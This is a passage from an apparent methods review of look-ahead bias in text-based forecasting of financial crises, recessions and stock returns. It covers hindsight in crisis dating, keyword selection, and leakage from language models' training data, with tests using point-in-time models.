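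To test whether the model could predict crises or only recognize them, Chen and colleagues changed the date it had to classify. When it used an OECD report to judge whether a country was currently in crisis, the AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.80 for a model based on stock market volatility. The OECD text also did well at identifying crises up to two years in the past. Accuracy fell steeply for forecasts six months ahead, and the AUC was barely 0.50 at one year, as would be expected if the reports describe events but do not anticipate them.

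They then removed the later months of each crisis and tried to identify only its start. Most models did worse at this than at identifying all crisis periods, and they did worst one to two years before onset. Two years before onset, the best predictor was the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far credit has risen above its trend and uses no text.

Reuters news articles gave better forecasts than the OECD reports. When the researchers refitted the model as new data arrived, it kept much of its accuracy even in forecasts three years ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that widely read news may partly cause crises, as when a report of trouble at a bank starts a run. However, they ran the test on crisis starts with the OECD text but not the Reuters articles. The Reuters scores therefore include countries already in crisis, and a model refitted after 2008 could gain accuracy by learning which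 words accompany a long crisis.

Most of the test also concerns one event, the global crisis of 2008, so the 24 countries provide far fewer than 24 independent tests. When the researchers chose the end of 2004 as the point to split the data, they already knew that the crisis would fall in the test period. They also raised the AUC to 0.92 by combining the models that had worked relatively well. Nobody could have chosen that combination in 2004, though the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

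### Leaving out years at random

Ristolainen and colleagues report much higher accuracy. They used a random forest to predict whether a crisis would start within the next one, two, three or four years. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts country-years by yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit grew by more than 10%. Each tree is fitted to about two-thirds of the data, chosen at random. In what is called an out-of-bag test, the researchers then score each country-year using only the trees fitted without it.

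Adding the headline topics to the economic data raised the out-of-bag AUC for crises within two years from 0.794 to 0.915. But if each tree uses a random two-thirds of the data, a tree fitted without Norway in 1897 has an 89% chance of including Norway in 1896, 1898 or both. Those years are very similar to 1897 because the predictors are three-year averages, and neighbouring averages share two of their three years. The forest can therefore score well by recognising the country and period, without learning anything that would help predict a future crisis.

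The results for different horizons support this suspicion. When the target is a crisis within two years, each crisis gives two neighbouring "yes" years, so a tree that recognises one can correctly label the other. A one-year target usually gives only one "yes" year per crisis, with a "no" on either side. At that horizon, the AUC with headlines was only 0.608, slightly below the 0.626 for economic data alone.

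Ristolainen and colleagues conclude that headlines reveal the build-up to a crisis rather than its onset. But a model that could identify both years before a crisis should also do well on the last one. Even if it ranked the earlier year perfectly, an average AUC of 0.915 across the two years would require about 0.83 for the later year. The same forecasts would therefore score roughly 0.8 or more on the one-year target. A model is harder to fit with half as many "yes" years, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a fall to 0.608.

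The researchers also ran a stricter test, re-estimating the forest every year from 1900 with only the observations available by then.

| Horizon and test | Economic data | With headlines | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, out-of-bag | 0.794 | 0.915 | 0.122 |
| 2 years, from 1900 | 0.705 | 0.751 | 0.046 |
| 3 years, out-of-bag | 0.838 | 0.949 | 0.111 |
| 3 years, from 1900 | 0.769 | 0.820 | 0.051 |
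| 4 years, out-of-bag | 0.827 | 0.958 | 0.131 |
| 4 years, from 1900 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.072 |

About 40% to 55% of the gain from headlines remains. This part is better evidence and is statistically significant at three and four years, though not quite at two. The significance test probably overstates the evidence because around half of the crises came in international clusters. A fully strict test would also limit the labels, not just the headlines, to what was known at the time. It would leave out recent years whose labels were still unknown, since nobody in 1906 knew whether a crisis would start by 1910.

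In 42 of the 72 crises, credit growth was not among the five indicators that contributed most to the prediction, and the most influential topics included "telegraphs and cables", "public appointments" and "promises". Ristolainen and colleagues suggest that "promises" may reflect government support for the property market before Norway's crisis of 1898. But the forest could also use topics like these as proxies for country and decade.

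### Crisis dates set years later

The list of crises is a second source of hindsight. No one publicly announces the start of a financial crisis, so experts usually date crises afterwards, sometimes many years later. Romer and Romer (2015), in *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, warn that experts may look harder for a crisis when they know a severe recession followed, or date the crisis's start earlier than people at the time would have.

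They compared their own reading of OECD reports with two widely used lists of financial crises, one by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff and one by IMF researchers.

| Source of dates | United States | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and Rogoff | 1984–1991 | 1987–1993 | 1992–1997 |
| IMF | 1988 | Late 1991–1993 | Late 1997–2001 |
| Romer and Romer | Early 1990–early 1992 | Sharp rise in late 1991 | Long distress, with a peak in late 1998 |

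Suppose a keyword count for the United States had jumped in mid-1989. The jump would have been five years late by the first list, a year late by the second, and about half a year early by the third. An analyst who chooses the list after seeing the count can therefore make a failed prediction look successful.

If a crisis is dated late, a keyword count can also seem to predict it, even after a researcher drops the months after onset. Chen and colleagues explain that the IMF list requires both serious distress among banks and significant government intervention, such as nationalising banks or guaranteeing their debts. Newspapers may write about a banking crisis for months before the government does enough to meet this definition. A count of "financial crisis" would then rise before the official start because journalists were already reporting the crisis.

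Ristolainen and colleagues checked for a version of this problem by removing all headlines from the last quarter of each year. The AUC for crises within two years hardly changed, so the result is unlikely to depend on crises that broke out in autumn but that experts dated to the next year. This check does not address cases like Norway, where the two lists are about four years apart. Headlines also still improved predictions when the researchers used other crisis lists, but they ran both checks with the out-of-bag method, which has the problem of neighbouring years.

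Crisis dates assigned in hindsight do more harm when researchers use them to fit a model than when they use them only to score its forecasts. It makes sense to judge a 2007 forecast against the best account of what happened next, whenever it was written. But, as with recession dates, a model "trained in 2007" should use only the labels available in 2007. In the headline study, the model for 1907 is trained on a list of crises that other researchers published in 2020. They used falls in bank share prices to identify crises that had involved no panic. A forecaster in 1907 could have known about many of those events, but not which ones economists would accept as crises a century later.

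### Dating crises from documents of the time

Romer and Romer propose dating crises from accounts written at the time. They read the OECD Economic Outlook, which has described each member economy twice a year since 1967, in about 2,000 words per country. They looked for signs that banks found it harder or more expensive to lend, such as rising loan defaults or difficulty raising funds, and graded each country in each half-year from 0 (no distress) to 15 (the worst crisis).

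Germany in late 1974 got a low grade because the OECD mentioned "strains" in its banking system but did not think they were affecting the wider economy. Sweden in early 1993 was a moderate crisis, with the capital of most major banks "rapidly eroding". Japan in late 1998, where banks were in "dire straits", was the worst case before 2008. *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries* (Romer and Romer, 2017) extended the series, which covers 24 countries, to 2012.

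A forecaster in mid-2007 could have graded all the reports published by then and fitted a model to the results. The grades also make exact start dates matter less, since a small error changes a grade by a point or two instead of relabeling a calm period as a crisis.

The OECD's analysts could have missed problems or played them down, because member governments have some input into the reports. The reports mention no financial distress in Spain in the late 1970s, although both of the other lists include a crisis there. Romer and Romer compared the reports with central banks' annual reports, IMF staff reports and the Wall Street Journal for eight major crises, and found broad agreement. Some hindsight may remain in the grades, because both economists knew how each episode had ended and graded episodes partly by comparing them with one another, including later ones.

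Chen and colleagues trained their main model to reproduce Romer and Romer's grades from the same reports that Romer and Romer had read, so its AUC of 0.91 largely measures how well an algorithm can imitate two economists. When Chen and colleagues used Reuters articles to identify crises on the IMF list, the word-based model's AUC was only 0.62, compared with 0.80 for stock market volatility. That test covered 62 countries, including many emerging markets, so the change from reports to news articles may not explain the whole difference between 0.91 and 0.62.

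## Language models that already know what happened

Instead of choosing keywords, a forecaster can ask a language model how worrying newspaper articles are. This removes the word list but not the hindsight, because the very large collections of text used to train language models include accounts of any famous event written after it happened. A model may therefore rate an article on subprime lending from early 2007 as more worrying than most readers did at the time.

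A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. If an event happens after the cutoff, the training data cannot describe its outcome, and a model without web search cannot look it up. For earlier events, text written after the forecast date may influence the model's answer, even if the forecaster supplies only text from that date. Some models have two cutoffs. Llama 2's general training text ends in September 2022, but the data Meta used to tune its behaviour run to July 2023.

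A sceptic can check a word list for terms that may have been chosen in hindsight, such as "subprime", but cannot read a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, in the same way. Researchers therefore look for hindsight in the model's answers.

### Asking a model for the keywords of 2006

An analyst might also ask a current model which words a forecaster should have tracked in 2006. The list would probably contain a lot of hindsight, though it would seem neutral because the analyst did not choose the words. This is an inference, since no study seems to have measured the hindsight in such a list. Much of the writing about the risks of 2006 dates from after the crash and concerns mortgages, leverage and liquidity. Few later writers had any reason to recall that bankers in 2006 ranked "too much regulation" as the top risk. A model that reproduces the common associations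 in its training text would therefore favour the words that turned out to matter. Recursive selection would not remove this hindsight if all the candidates came from the model's list.

The closest evidence is in Sarkar and Vafa's *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024). They gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019, in which managers discussed their company's results with investors. They asked the model for each company's risks in 2020 and told it to consider only information up to the call, but 6.8% of the answers contained "COVID-19", a term that did not exist when the calls took place. The answer for Zoom, the video-meeting company, also mentioned competition as "more companies shift to remote work".

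An analyst would notice "COVID-19" on a list for 2019 and delete it. Hindsight is harder to spot in ordinary words, so Sarkar and Vafa repeated the test with earnings calls from late 2018, asking the model for the risks of 2019.

| Terms in the model's answer | Risks for 2019 | Risks for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Either of these or "supply chain" | 19.7% | 26.6% |

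They take the increase in the second row as a sign of subtler leakage, because supply chains became a much bigger worry in 2020. But most of that increase comes from the disease terms. Subtracting the rows shows that 17.5% of answers for 2019 and 18.6% for 2020 mentioned supply chains without mentioning disease, a difference that chance could easily produce in two samples of 1,000. The test therefore gives clear evidence of leakage in words that name the event, but very little in words that only became more relevant.

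A list for 2006 would be harder to check. "Subprime", "leverage" and "housing bubble" were all in print by then, so a search for words that did not yet exist would not flag them. Sarkar and Vafa describe their tests as one-sided, meaning that a positive result proves leakage but a negative one does not rule it out. A researcher could measure the hindsight in a keyword list by giving the same question to a current model and to one trained only on text from before 2007, then comparing the answers.

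### Instructions and hidden names

Sarkar and Vafa also asked Llama 2 to pick the winners of 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. They gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates and told it to use only information from before election day. Researchers usually treat very close elections as unpredictable, yet the model was right 70% to 80% of the time even when the margin was between 0.5% and 2%. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. If its editors updated some of them after the election, part of the model's accuracy could come from the prompt rather than from training.

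Telling a model to ignore later events reduces leakage but does not stop it. In Sarkar and Vafa's earnings-call test, 6.8% of answers included "COVID-19" with the instruction and 12.2% without it. Training mixes text from all dates into the same parameters, so an instruction cannot reliably switch off only the later knowledge. An instruction may also make leakage harder to detect, because the model could avoid writing "COVID-19" but still rank disease unusually high, which would give the analyst a biased list that looks clean. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* cites a similar finding by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, whose models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly despite instructions to respect historical dates.

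Another approach is to hide the names and dates that could prompt recall. Sarkar and Vafa removed years and months from 1,000 earnings calls held between 2003 and 2022, then asked GPT-4 to guess each call's year. The guesses had a correlation of 0.79 with the true year. In a smaller test, GPT-4 identified 70% of companies after the researchers removed company names, and 61% after they removed product names too. Cutting more text would hide the company better but also remove information a forecast needs. Sarkar and Vafa point out that "slow and steady" may mean something different for a manufacturer than for a technology firm.

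### Forecasts about days the model can recall

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a test for any model that reports the probabilities of its possible answers. For each company and day, the researchers ask the model whether the share price rose or fell, giving it only the company's name, its ticker and the date. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how strongly the model seems to recall the outcome. On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. When asked about the day of that rise without any news, Meta's Llama 3.3 gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

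The researchers then test whether the model's forecasts from headlines work better where recall is strong. The model rates each headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, and they fit the regression

$$r_{i,t+1} = a_i + b_t + \varphi\, s_{it} + \eta\, L_{i,t+1} + \delta\, s_{it}L_{i,t+1} + u_{i,t+1}$$

Here $r$ is the next day's return for company $i$, $s$ is the headline rating, $L$ is the recall measure, and $u$ is the unexplained part of the return. The terms $a_i$ and $b_t$ allow for differences in average returns between companies and between days. The coefficient $\varphi$ measures how well the rating predicts returns when the model recalls nothing, and $\delta$ measures how much better it predicts them when recall is complete. A positive $\delta$ indicates look-ahead bias.

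The estimate of $\delta$ was 0.162 (t = 3.64) on 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. A one-step better rating was associated with a next-day return 0.141 percentage points higher where recall was zero and 0.303 points higher where it was complete. Across all headlines, the difference was 0.21 points, so about a third of the rating's apparent predictive power disappears when only the part without recall is counted. That share is rough because the researchers designed the test to detect look-ahead bias, not to measure it.

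A positive $\delta$ could also arise because recall was strongest in 2020 and headlines may move prices more in turbulent periods. The researchers reran the regression on headlines from 2024, after Llama 3.3's training cutoff, and $\delta$ was no longer significant. But recall was below 0.0001 for every headline that year, which left almost no variation to test, so the result is consistent with either explanation. Their stronger evidence, which the effect of news on prices cannot explain, comes from asking the recall question with no headline in the prompt. The direction the model recalled predicted returns between 2012 and 2023 with a t-statistic of 3.53, but only where recall was strong.

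The researchers ran the same test on forecasts of companies' capital spending, using 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020. $\delta$ was again positive, with a t-statistic of 2.01. However, average recall never rose much above 0.05 in any year, so recall could account for only about 5% of the forecasts' average power. Recall peaked in 2008 and 2020, years that matter a great deal in backtests of crisis and recession forecasts.

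### Models trained up to a chosen date

Point-in-time language models avoid the problem by training only on text published before a cutoff date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces two series of these models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The 1999 versions were trained on text published before 2000, and each later version continues training on another year's text. To check for leaks, the researchers had ChronoBERT fill in the name of the president inaugurated after each US election. No version named a president first elected after its cutoff.

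They then used the models to predict next-day stock returns from Dow Jones headlines between January 2008 and July 2023. Each model turned a company's headlines into an embedding, and a regression fitted only on earlier months turned the embedding into a forecast. Every day, a trading strategy bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest.

| Model | End of training text | Annual Sharpe ratio |
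|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | December 2023 | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT | Year before each forecast | 4.80 |
| ChronoGPT | Year before each forecast | 4.48 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 4.18 |
| StoriesLM | 1963 | 3.42 |

He and colleagues conclude that look-ahead bias is "modest" here. Llama 3.1's lead is statistically significant over ChronoGPT but not over ChronoBERT. Neither gap isolates the effect of the training date, because Llama 3.1 has more than 50 times as many parameters as either model. He and colleagues also ran each yearly version of their own models on all the headlines, which is a better comparison. The results were similar across versions, even though the later ones were trained on text about much more of the test period. StoriesLM, which was trained on old newspapers, also did surprisingly well, so much of the strategy's success must come from general language ability and the regression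 rather than knowledge of recent events.

For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Ordinary examples for teaching the models to follow instructions would have brought in later knowledge, so they had a current language model turn documents from each year into questions and answers. A program then rejected any pair containing words, other than connecting words, that were not in the source document.

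The models classified headlines from 61,290 company-days between 2014 and 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. In the clean test, the version trained up to the year before classified each year's headlines. In the exposed test, the 2024 version classified all of them. The regression figures below show how many basis points higher the next day's return was when the headline score was one standard deviation higher, not the daily return of a portfolio.

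| Model | Regression, clean | Regression, exposed | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| DatedGPT-instruct | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

PIT-4B is a larger point-in-time series by Kelly and colleagues. Exposure to later text raised its regression figure by about 10% and DatedGPT's by about 17%. The table lists ChronoGPT's gain as 0.0, although its Sharpe ratio doubled. The 0.0 may just be how the table reports an insignificant result, because the underlying coefficient rose from 0.071 to 0.189. Either way, ChronoGPT was so weak at this task that its results provide little evidence about look-ahead bias.

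Yan and colleagues emphasise a much larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points for DatedGPT. To estimate it, they regress returns on the clean score and on the difference between the exposed and clean scores. The coefficient on the difference can be positive even without hindsight. If two models with the same cutoff misread different headlines, the second is sometimes right where the first is wrong, so the difference between their scores helps to predict returns. The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is a better guide to the size of the bias.

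Even that rise may partly reflect better general ability. The instruction-tuned DatedGPT models' average score on standard language tests rose from 39.4 for the 2013 version to 41.8 for the 2024 version. Yan and colleagues think better data are an unlikely explanation, because every version was trained on about the same amount of text and PIT-4B's clean versions performed steadily after 2014.

A training cutoff does not remove every form of hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa warn that old text can carry later knowledge if someone selected it with that knowledge, for example by keeping only news about companies that survived. Both ChronoBERT and DatedGPT learned from text that a recent program had rated as educational. This probably matters little for stock returns, because such a rating has no obvious link to them. More fundamentally, nobody had a model like ChronoBERT in 2008, so its Sharpe ratio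 of 4.80 does not show what an investor could have earned then.

Dated models also tend to be small. Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, trained a model only on text from 1976 to 1995, partly to keep it from mixing meanings from different eras, such as "running a program" before and after computers. They say that such models handle long texts less well than large commercial ones and recommend choosing a model to suit the task. Hindsight is a serious risk when the answer goes beyond the supplied text, as in predicting how the market will react to an earnings call, and a smaller one when a model classifies text according to precise rules. By this standard, it is fairly safe to have a current model count articles that report bank failures, but asking it for the keywords of 2006 risks hindsight. ChronoGPT's 2006 version could suggest keywords without hindsight, but it has only 124 million parameters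 and would probably give a poor list.

### When later training makes forecasts worse

Training on later data does not always improve a backtest. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that use past stock returns instead of text. They trained a separate version of each of five model types for every year. For each forecast month from 2001 on, they compared the version trained on data up to the end of the previous year with versions whose training data ran up to three years later. All versions received the same past returns and predicted the average US market return over the next one, three, six or twelve months.

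Among models trained on US companies, the later versions had larger average squared errors in 18 of the 20 combinations of model type and horizon. In the median case, the increase was about 6% of the squared error of a forecast that used the historical average. Chen and colleagues also checked whether updating a model by a year increases the error in itself. An update that added only data from before the forecast date reduced the error by 0.72 percentage points on the same scale, while the next update, which added data from the forecast year, increased it by 5.65 points.

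Their explanation starts from the error of the clean forecast, $e$, and the amount by which later training changes that forecast, $D$. The new error is $e - D$, so the reduction in squared error is

$$e^2 - (e-D)^2 = 2eD - D^2$$

Later training helps only if $2eD$ is larger than $D^2$ on average, which requires changes that tend to go in the right direction without overshooting too far. If the clean forecast is one point too low, raising it by one point removes the error, but raising it by three points makes the squared error four times as large. Later training changed the US models' forecasts a good deal, but the changes did not match the errors well enough to help.

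The result depended on the training data. For models trained on companies around the world, later training reduced the error for the US market by a median of 1.37 percentage points. When the researchers added investment-factor returns to the worldwide data, later training increased the error by 3.64 points. The reduction may partly reflect a weaker starting point, since US data gave the best clean forecasts in most cases.

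These models forecast from past returns, so they had less opportunity than a language model to recall specific outcomes. A headline names a company and describes an event, and many later articles may say what happened next. A series of past returns contains no such cue, so training on later data mostly changes the general patterns a model applies, and patterns from 2015 may not suit 2010. This is an inference, but it would explain why later data helped the text models and usually hurt these ones. Even if later data makes the forecast worse, the backtest still uses information that nobody had on the forecast date.

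### Scores before and after the cutoff

Researchers often defend a backtest by showing that a model did about as well after its training cutoff as before. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 in *ChatGPT and Deepseek* to label front-page Wall Street Journal headlines as good or bad news and predict the stock market from 2006 to 2022. They acknowledge that GPT-3.5 learned from text up to September 2021, but argue that word meanings are stable and report no significant drop in performance after that date. They also note that GPT-4, trained on later text, did slightly worse. But GPT-3.5's training already covered all but the last 15 months of the test, so GPT-4's later text could add little information about the test period.

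Steady performance after a model's cutoff is weak evidence against look-ahead bias because some periods are easier to predict than others. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Llama 3.3's ratings of headlines predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024, after its cutoff, as they had before. Comparing the two periods would have suggested no look-ahead bias, even though the recall test detected some.

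Researchers can also mistake legitimate knowledge for leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have learned the answers in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because information about the period just before a model's cutoff helps it answer questions about the following months. The same pattern would look like leakage to a researcher comparing scores before and after a cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers cannot separate the two effects using forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions they collect.

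They also work out where leakage should inflate scores most. Suppose that an honest forecast would have squared error $b_0$, and that recall moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is $1-w$ times as large, so the squared error falls by

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w)$$

Hindsight inflates scores most on events that surprised people. If the honest forecast of a crisis was 10% and the crisis happened, the squared error $b_0$ of that forecast is 0.81. Moving the forecast 30% of the way towards certainty raises it to 37% and cuts the squared error to about 0.40. In a calm year with an honest forecast of 5%, even perfect recall could reduce the squared error by only 0.0025.

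To measure the inflation, Zhang and Stadie need outside information about how the model would have done without leakage. One method is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, assuming that genuine forecasting skill changes gradually. Another is to compare the model with a clean model, which could not have learned any of the answers but whose skill varies over time in the same way. Suppose the tested model's average squared error rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the clean model's rises from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. The tested model's error rose by 0.03 more, so the estimated inflation is 0.03 and the adjusted error before the cutoff is 0.17. The comparison fails if the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, because it then counts the tested model's legitimate advantage as leakage.

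Zhang and Stadie checked their methods by creating leakage deliberately. They trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents were the same except that one copy's included the outcomes. One such document per question reduced the average squared error by about 0.01, and 64 reduced it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was about 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth. The method that tests for a jump at the cutoff detected the leakage, but its estimate of 0.052 was about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which pushed the model towards answering "no" to later questions too and worsened its scores on them. An adjustment based on the jump would have overcorrected the score.

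Tests of models already in use showed one clear case. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when compared with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. Only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and a second comparison, with other companies' models, gave a smaller jump that was not significant. Three other leading models also showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs in the second comparison. But that comparison could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, and planting sixteen documents per question had an effect of only about 0.04, so a model could have learned a good deal about the answers without showing a significant jump.

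### Why the estimates differ

For stock headlines, the estimates run from almost nothing in He and colleagues' comparison of yearly versions, through 10% to 17% in the DatedGPT tests, to about a third in the recall regression. The studies differed in how directly a model's memory could affect the forecast. He and colleagues passed embeddings through a regression fitted on earlier months, which had no direct way to turn a memory of one event into a forecast for that day. The other two studies asked the model to judge each headline, so it could use any outcome it recalled. Model size probably matters too, since Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, can store far more individual outcomes than DatedGPT, with 1.3 billion.

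These figures are also averages over many thousands of headlines, most of them about routine events that few people wrote about later. Crises and recessions are rare, they surprise most forecasters, and writers discuss them for years afterwards. Zhang and Stadie's formula implies that hindsight inflates scores most for such events, and the peaks in recall in 2008 and 2020 support this. A backtest in which a current model predicts the 2008 crisis, or chooses the keywords for predicting it, is therefore probably more inflated than the stock-market averages suggest. No controlled comparison has measured how much more, and with so few crises since 1990, even a comparison of dated models could give only a rough answer.

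## Building text features from what was known at the time

A forecaster can keep most later knowledge out of a backtest by building each date's word list only from material that existed on that date. The simplest way is to fix the list before the test period begins. The forecaster can also reselect the words at each forecast origin, or re-estimate a topic model on a moving window of past text.

### Lists fixed before the first forecast

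The steps are:

1. Set the date of the first forecast in the test.
2. Take a word list that someone published before that date, or draw one from older publications.
3. Write down how to count the words and whether a rise is good or bad news.
4. Apply the list to every later month without changing it.

Economists often use Harvard IV-4, a psychological dictionary that sorts words into categories such as positive and negative. It is decades older than the 2008 crisis. An article's score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total:

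$$S = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}$$

*Making text count* (Kalamara, Turrell and colleagues, 2019), the source of the neural-network forecasts of the British economy, gives an example of scoring text with a financial dictionary. The sentence "The current direction of policy is very bad" scores −0.25 because one of the four words left after removing uninformative words like "the" and "very" is negative.

A general dictionary misclassifies some words in financial text, such as "liability", which means a drawback in ordinary speech but is a routine entry in company accounts. Loughran and McDonald published a finance dictionary in 2011 to correct such errors, but a strict backtest cannot use it for forecasts before that year. Another option is to draw words from old documents in the same field, as the Federal Reserve study of crises did with OECD reports from before 1981.

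A word list from outside the newspapers under study can still postdate the events in the test. The best ready-made measure in Kalamara and colleagues' comparison was a financial stability dictionary from 2017, which they applied to newspapers from 1990 on. They thought it unlikely that its creators had relied on hindsight, because it contains no proper nouns and consists almost entirely of general words such as "sluggish". They worried more that much of the variation in their data came from the financial crisis, which a dictionary of financial stress is well suited to capture. Choosing that dictionary in 2019 can therefore introduce hindsight even if its creators used none in choosing the words.

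In *Forecasting with Economic News*, Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022) forecast US growth, industrial production, employment and inflation using only the economic figures available at each date. They were less strict about their search terms, which they chose themselves with the help of a World Bank word list and with the stated aim of predicting economic activity. Their financial-sector terms include "derivative", "lending" and "real estate", which someone who remembers 2008 would be more likely to pick. Their "economy" indicator, which tracks only that word, is much easier to defend, and it was very often their best text predictor of GDP and employment.

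### Lists built to measure something

Researchers also make word lists to measure the present or the past, and can reasonably use later data to do so. In *Policy News and Stock Market Volatility*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2019) wanted a newspaper index that would follow the VIX, a measure of expected stock market volatility derived from option prices. They started with short sets of terms for the economy, the stock market and volatility. They then tried 2,048 combinations of the market and volatility terms on a sample of articles from 1990 to 2015, and kept the one whose monthly count explained the largest share of the variation in the VIX.

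The winning combination counts articles that contain an economic term, a stock market term, and one of "volatility", "volatile", "uncertain", "uncertainty", "risk" or "risky". "VIX" was a candidate but did not make the final list.

The value of this index for 2007 therefore depends on which words fitted the VIX in 2008. Baker and colleagues limited the problem by starting with few terms and leaving out names such as "Lehman Brothers" and "Bernanke", which might fit the past well but fail on new data. They did use such names in separate indexes that divide the articles by topic. Their monetary policy list includes "Bernanke", "Jerome Powell" and "taper tantrum", a phrase from 2013. Including these terms is sensible for explaining what journalists thought was moving the market, but a forecaster who used the monetary policy index in a backtest would be relying on words that nobody could have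 listed at the time.

They fixed the words in 2018 and have updated the index in the same way since, so later years are a test on new data. The table gives the share of variance that the index explains in the same day or month.

| Target | 1985–2018 | 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| VIX, daily | 0.210 | 0.245 |
| VIX, monthly | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| Actual volatility, monthly | 0.649 | 0.543 |

The monthly figures fell somewhat, but the words still worked through a pandemic that nobody had in mind when choosing them. The search could not have produced the original fit by luck. The best of 2,048 useless counts would explain only about 4% of the variance over 312 independent months by the best-of-$N$ formula, or about 20% if volatility were so persistent that those months held only as much information as 50 independent ones.

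General words may also stay useful longer than specific ones. Baker and colleagues compared a version of their index for 1928 to 1984 with an older index, which was built by using machine learning to fit a large vocabulary to the VIX. The older index is almost flat over those years, while theirs follows much of the market's actual volatility. They credit their short word list and its lack of terms tied to particular episodes. But they also had the full text of six newspapers, while the older index uses only front-page headlines and abstracts from one.

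### The FEARS index

Recursive selection gives past data more influence over the list. Da, Engelberg and Gao (2013), in *The Sum of All FEARS*, used it to build an index of investors' worry from American Google searches between 2004 and 2011. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 149 economic words with a positive or negative meaning from established dictionaries.
2. They looked up the searches that Google listed as related to each word, which gave 1,245 search terms.
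3. They removed terms with too little data or no clear economic meaning, leaving 118.
4. They calculated the daily change in searches for each term and put the changes on a common scale.
5. Every six months, they used all the data so far to measure how each term's searches had moved with the stock market on the same day.
6. They combined the 30 terms with the most negative relation into an index for the next six months, then ranked all 118 terms again.

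The last two steps matter a great deal. Suppose that all 118 terms were useless and that a researcher ranked them on the full sample. The 30 lowest t-statistics would average about −1.26. If the terms were independent, combining them would cancel much of the noise and give the index a t-statistic of about

$$-1.26 \times \sqrt{30} \approx -6.9$$

on the same data. Even if every pair of terms had a correlation of 0.1, it would be about −3.3. In the six months after each ranking, the expected value is zero. Combining many weak predictors thus makes hindsight selection more dangerous than picking a single winner, and testing each list only on later data removes this bias.

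On days when the index was one standard deviation higher, the stock market fell by an extra 19 basis points, then regained 14.4 basis points over the next two days. Da and colleagues interpret this as worry temporarily pushing prices too low. Only the rebound is a forecast, since a trader who sees the day's searches after the close cannot profit from that day's fall. The rebound is also the more convincing result, because the terms were ranked using same-day returns, which did not favour terms that came before a recovery.

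The steps before the ranking still use some later knowledge. The related searches were the ones Google suggested when the researchers downloaded them. The first draft of the paper dates from September 2009, and the data run to 2011, so the suggestions probably reflected what people had searched for during the crisis. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed raised this objection to Google Sets. Zhong and Raghib's search terms, which are chosen afresh every week, have a similar weakness.

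The check for sufficient data also appears to cover the whole sample. A phrase that hardly anyone searched for in 2005 could pass because millions of people searched for it in 2008. The common scale appears to use the whole sample too, but this matters less because dividing a term's changes by a constant affects only its weight among the 30, not its t-statistic or rank.

Da and colleagues also cite a full-sample result to justify keeping only terms with a negative relation to the market. This is a more direct form of hindsight than the scaling, because the index uses that same relation. A researcher in 2004 might have made the same choice, reasoning that worried people search more than contented ones, but might also have tried an index of optimism.

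A forecaster could repair the design by starting with only the 149 dictionary words, repeating the data check at each ranking, and using past data to decide whether to include positive terms. The rebound would probably survive, at least in part, because the rankings used only past returns. But the candidate list favours searches that became common in late 2008, when the market had unusually large falls and recoveries, so the 14.4 points may still be too high.

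### Dictionaries that change over time

An algorithm can also choose the words that predict best. In *Time-Varying Dictionary and the Predictive Power of FED Minutes*, Lima, Godeiro and Mohsin (2021) forecast US output growth using the minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. At each date, they use machine learning to find the most predictive words, turn those words into a few predictors, and add these to a regression on past growth. The word list can change with every forecast.

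One method in *TextForecast* (Lima and Godeiro, 2022), the software that applies this approach, is the lasso. It chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \left(y_{t+h} - \sum_j \beta_j x_{jt}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

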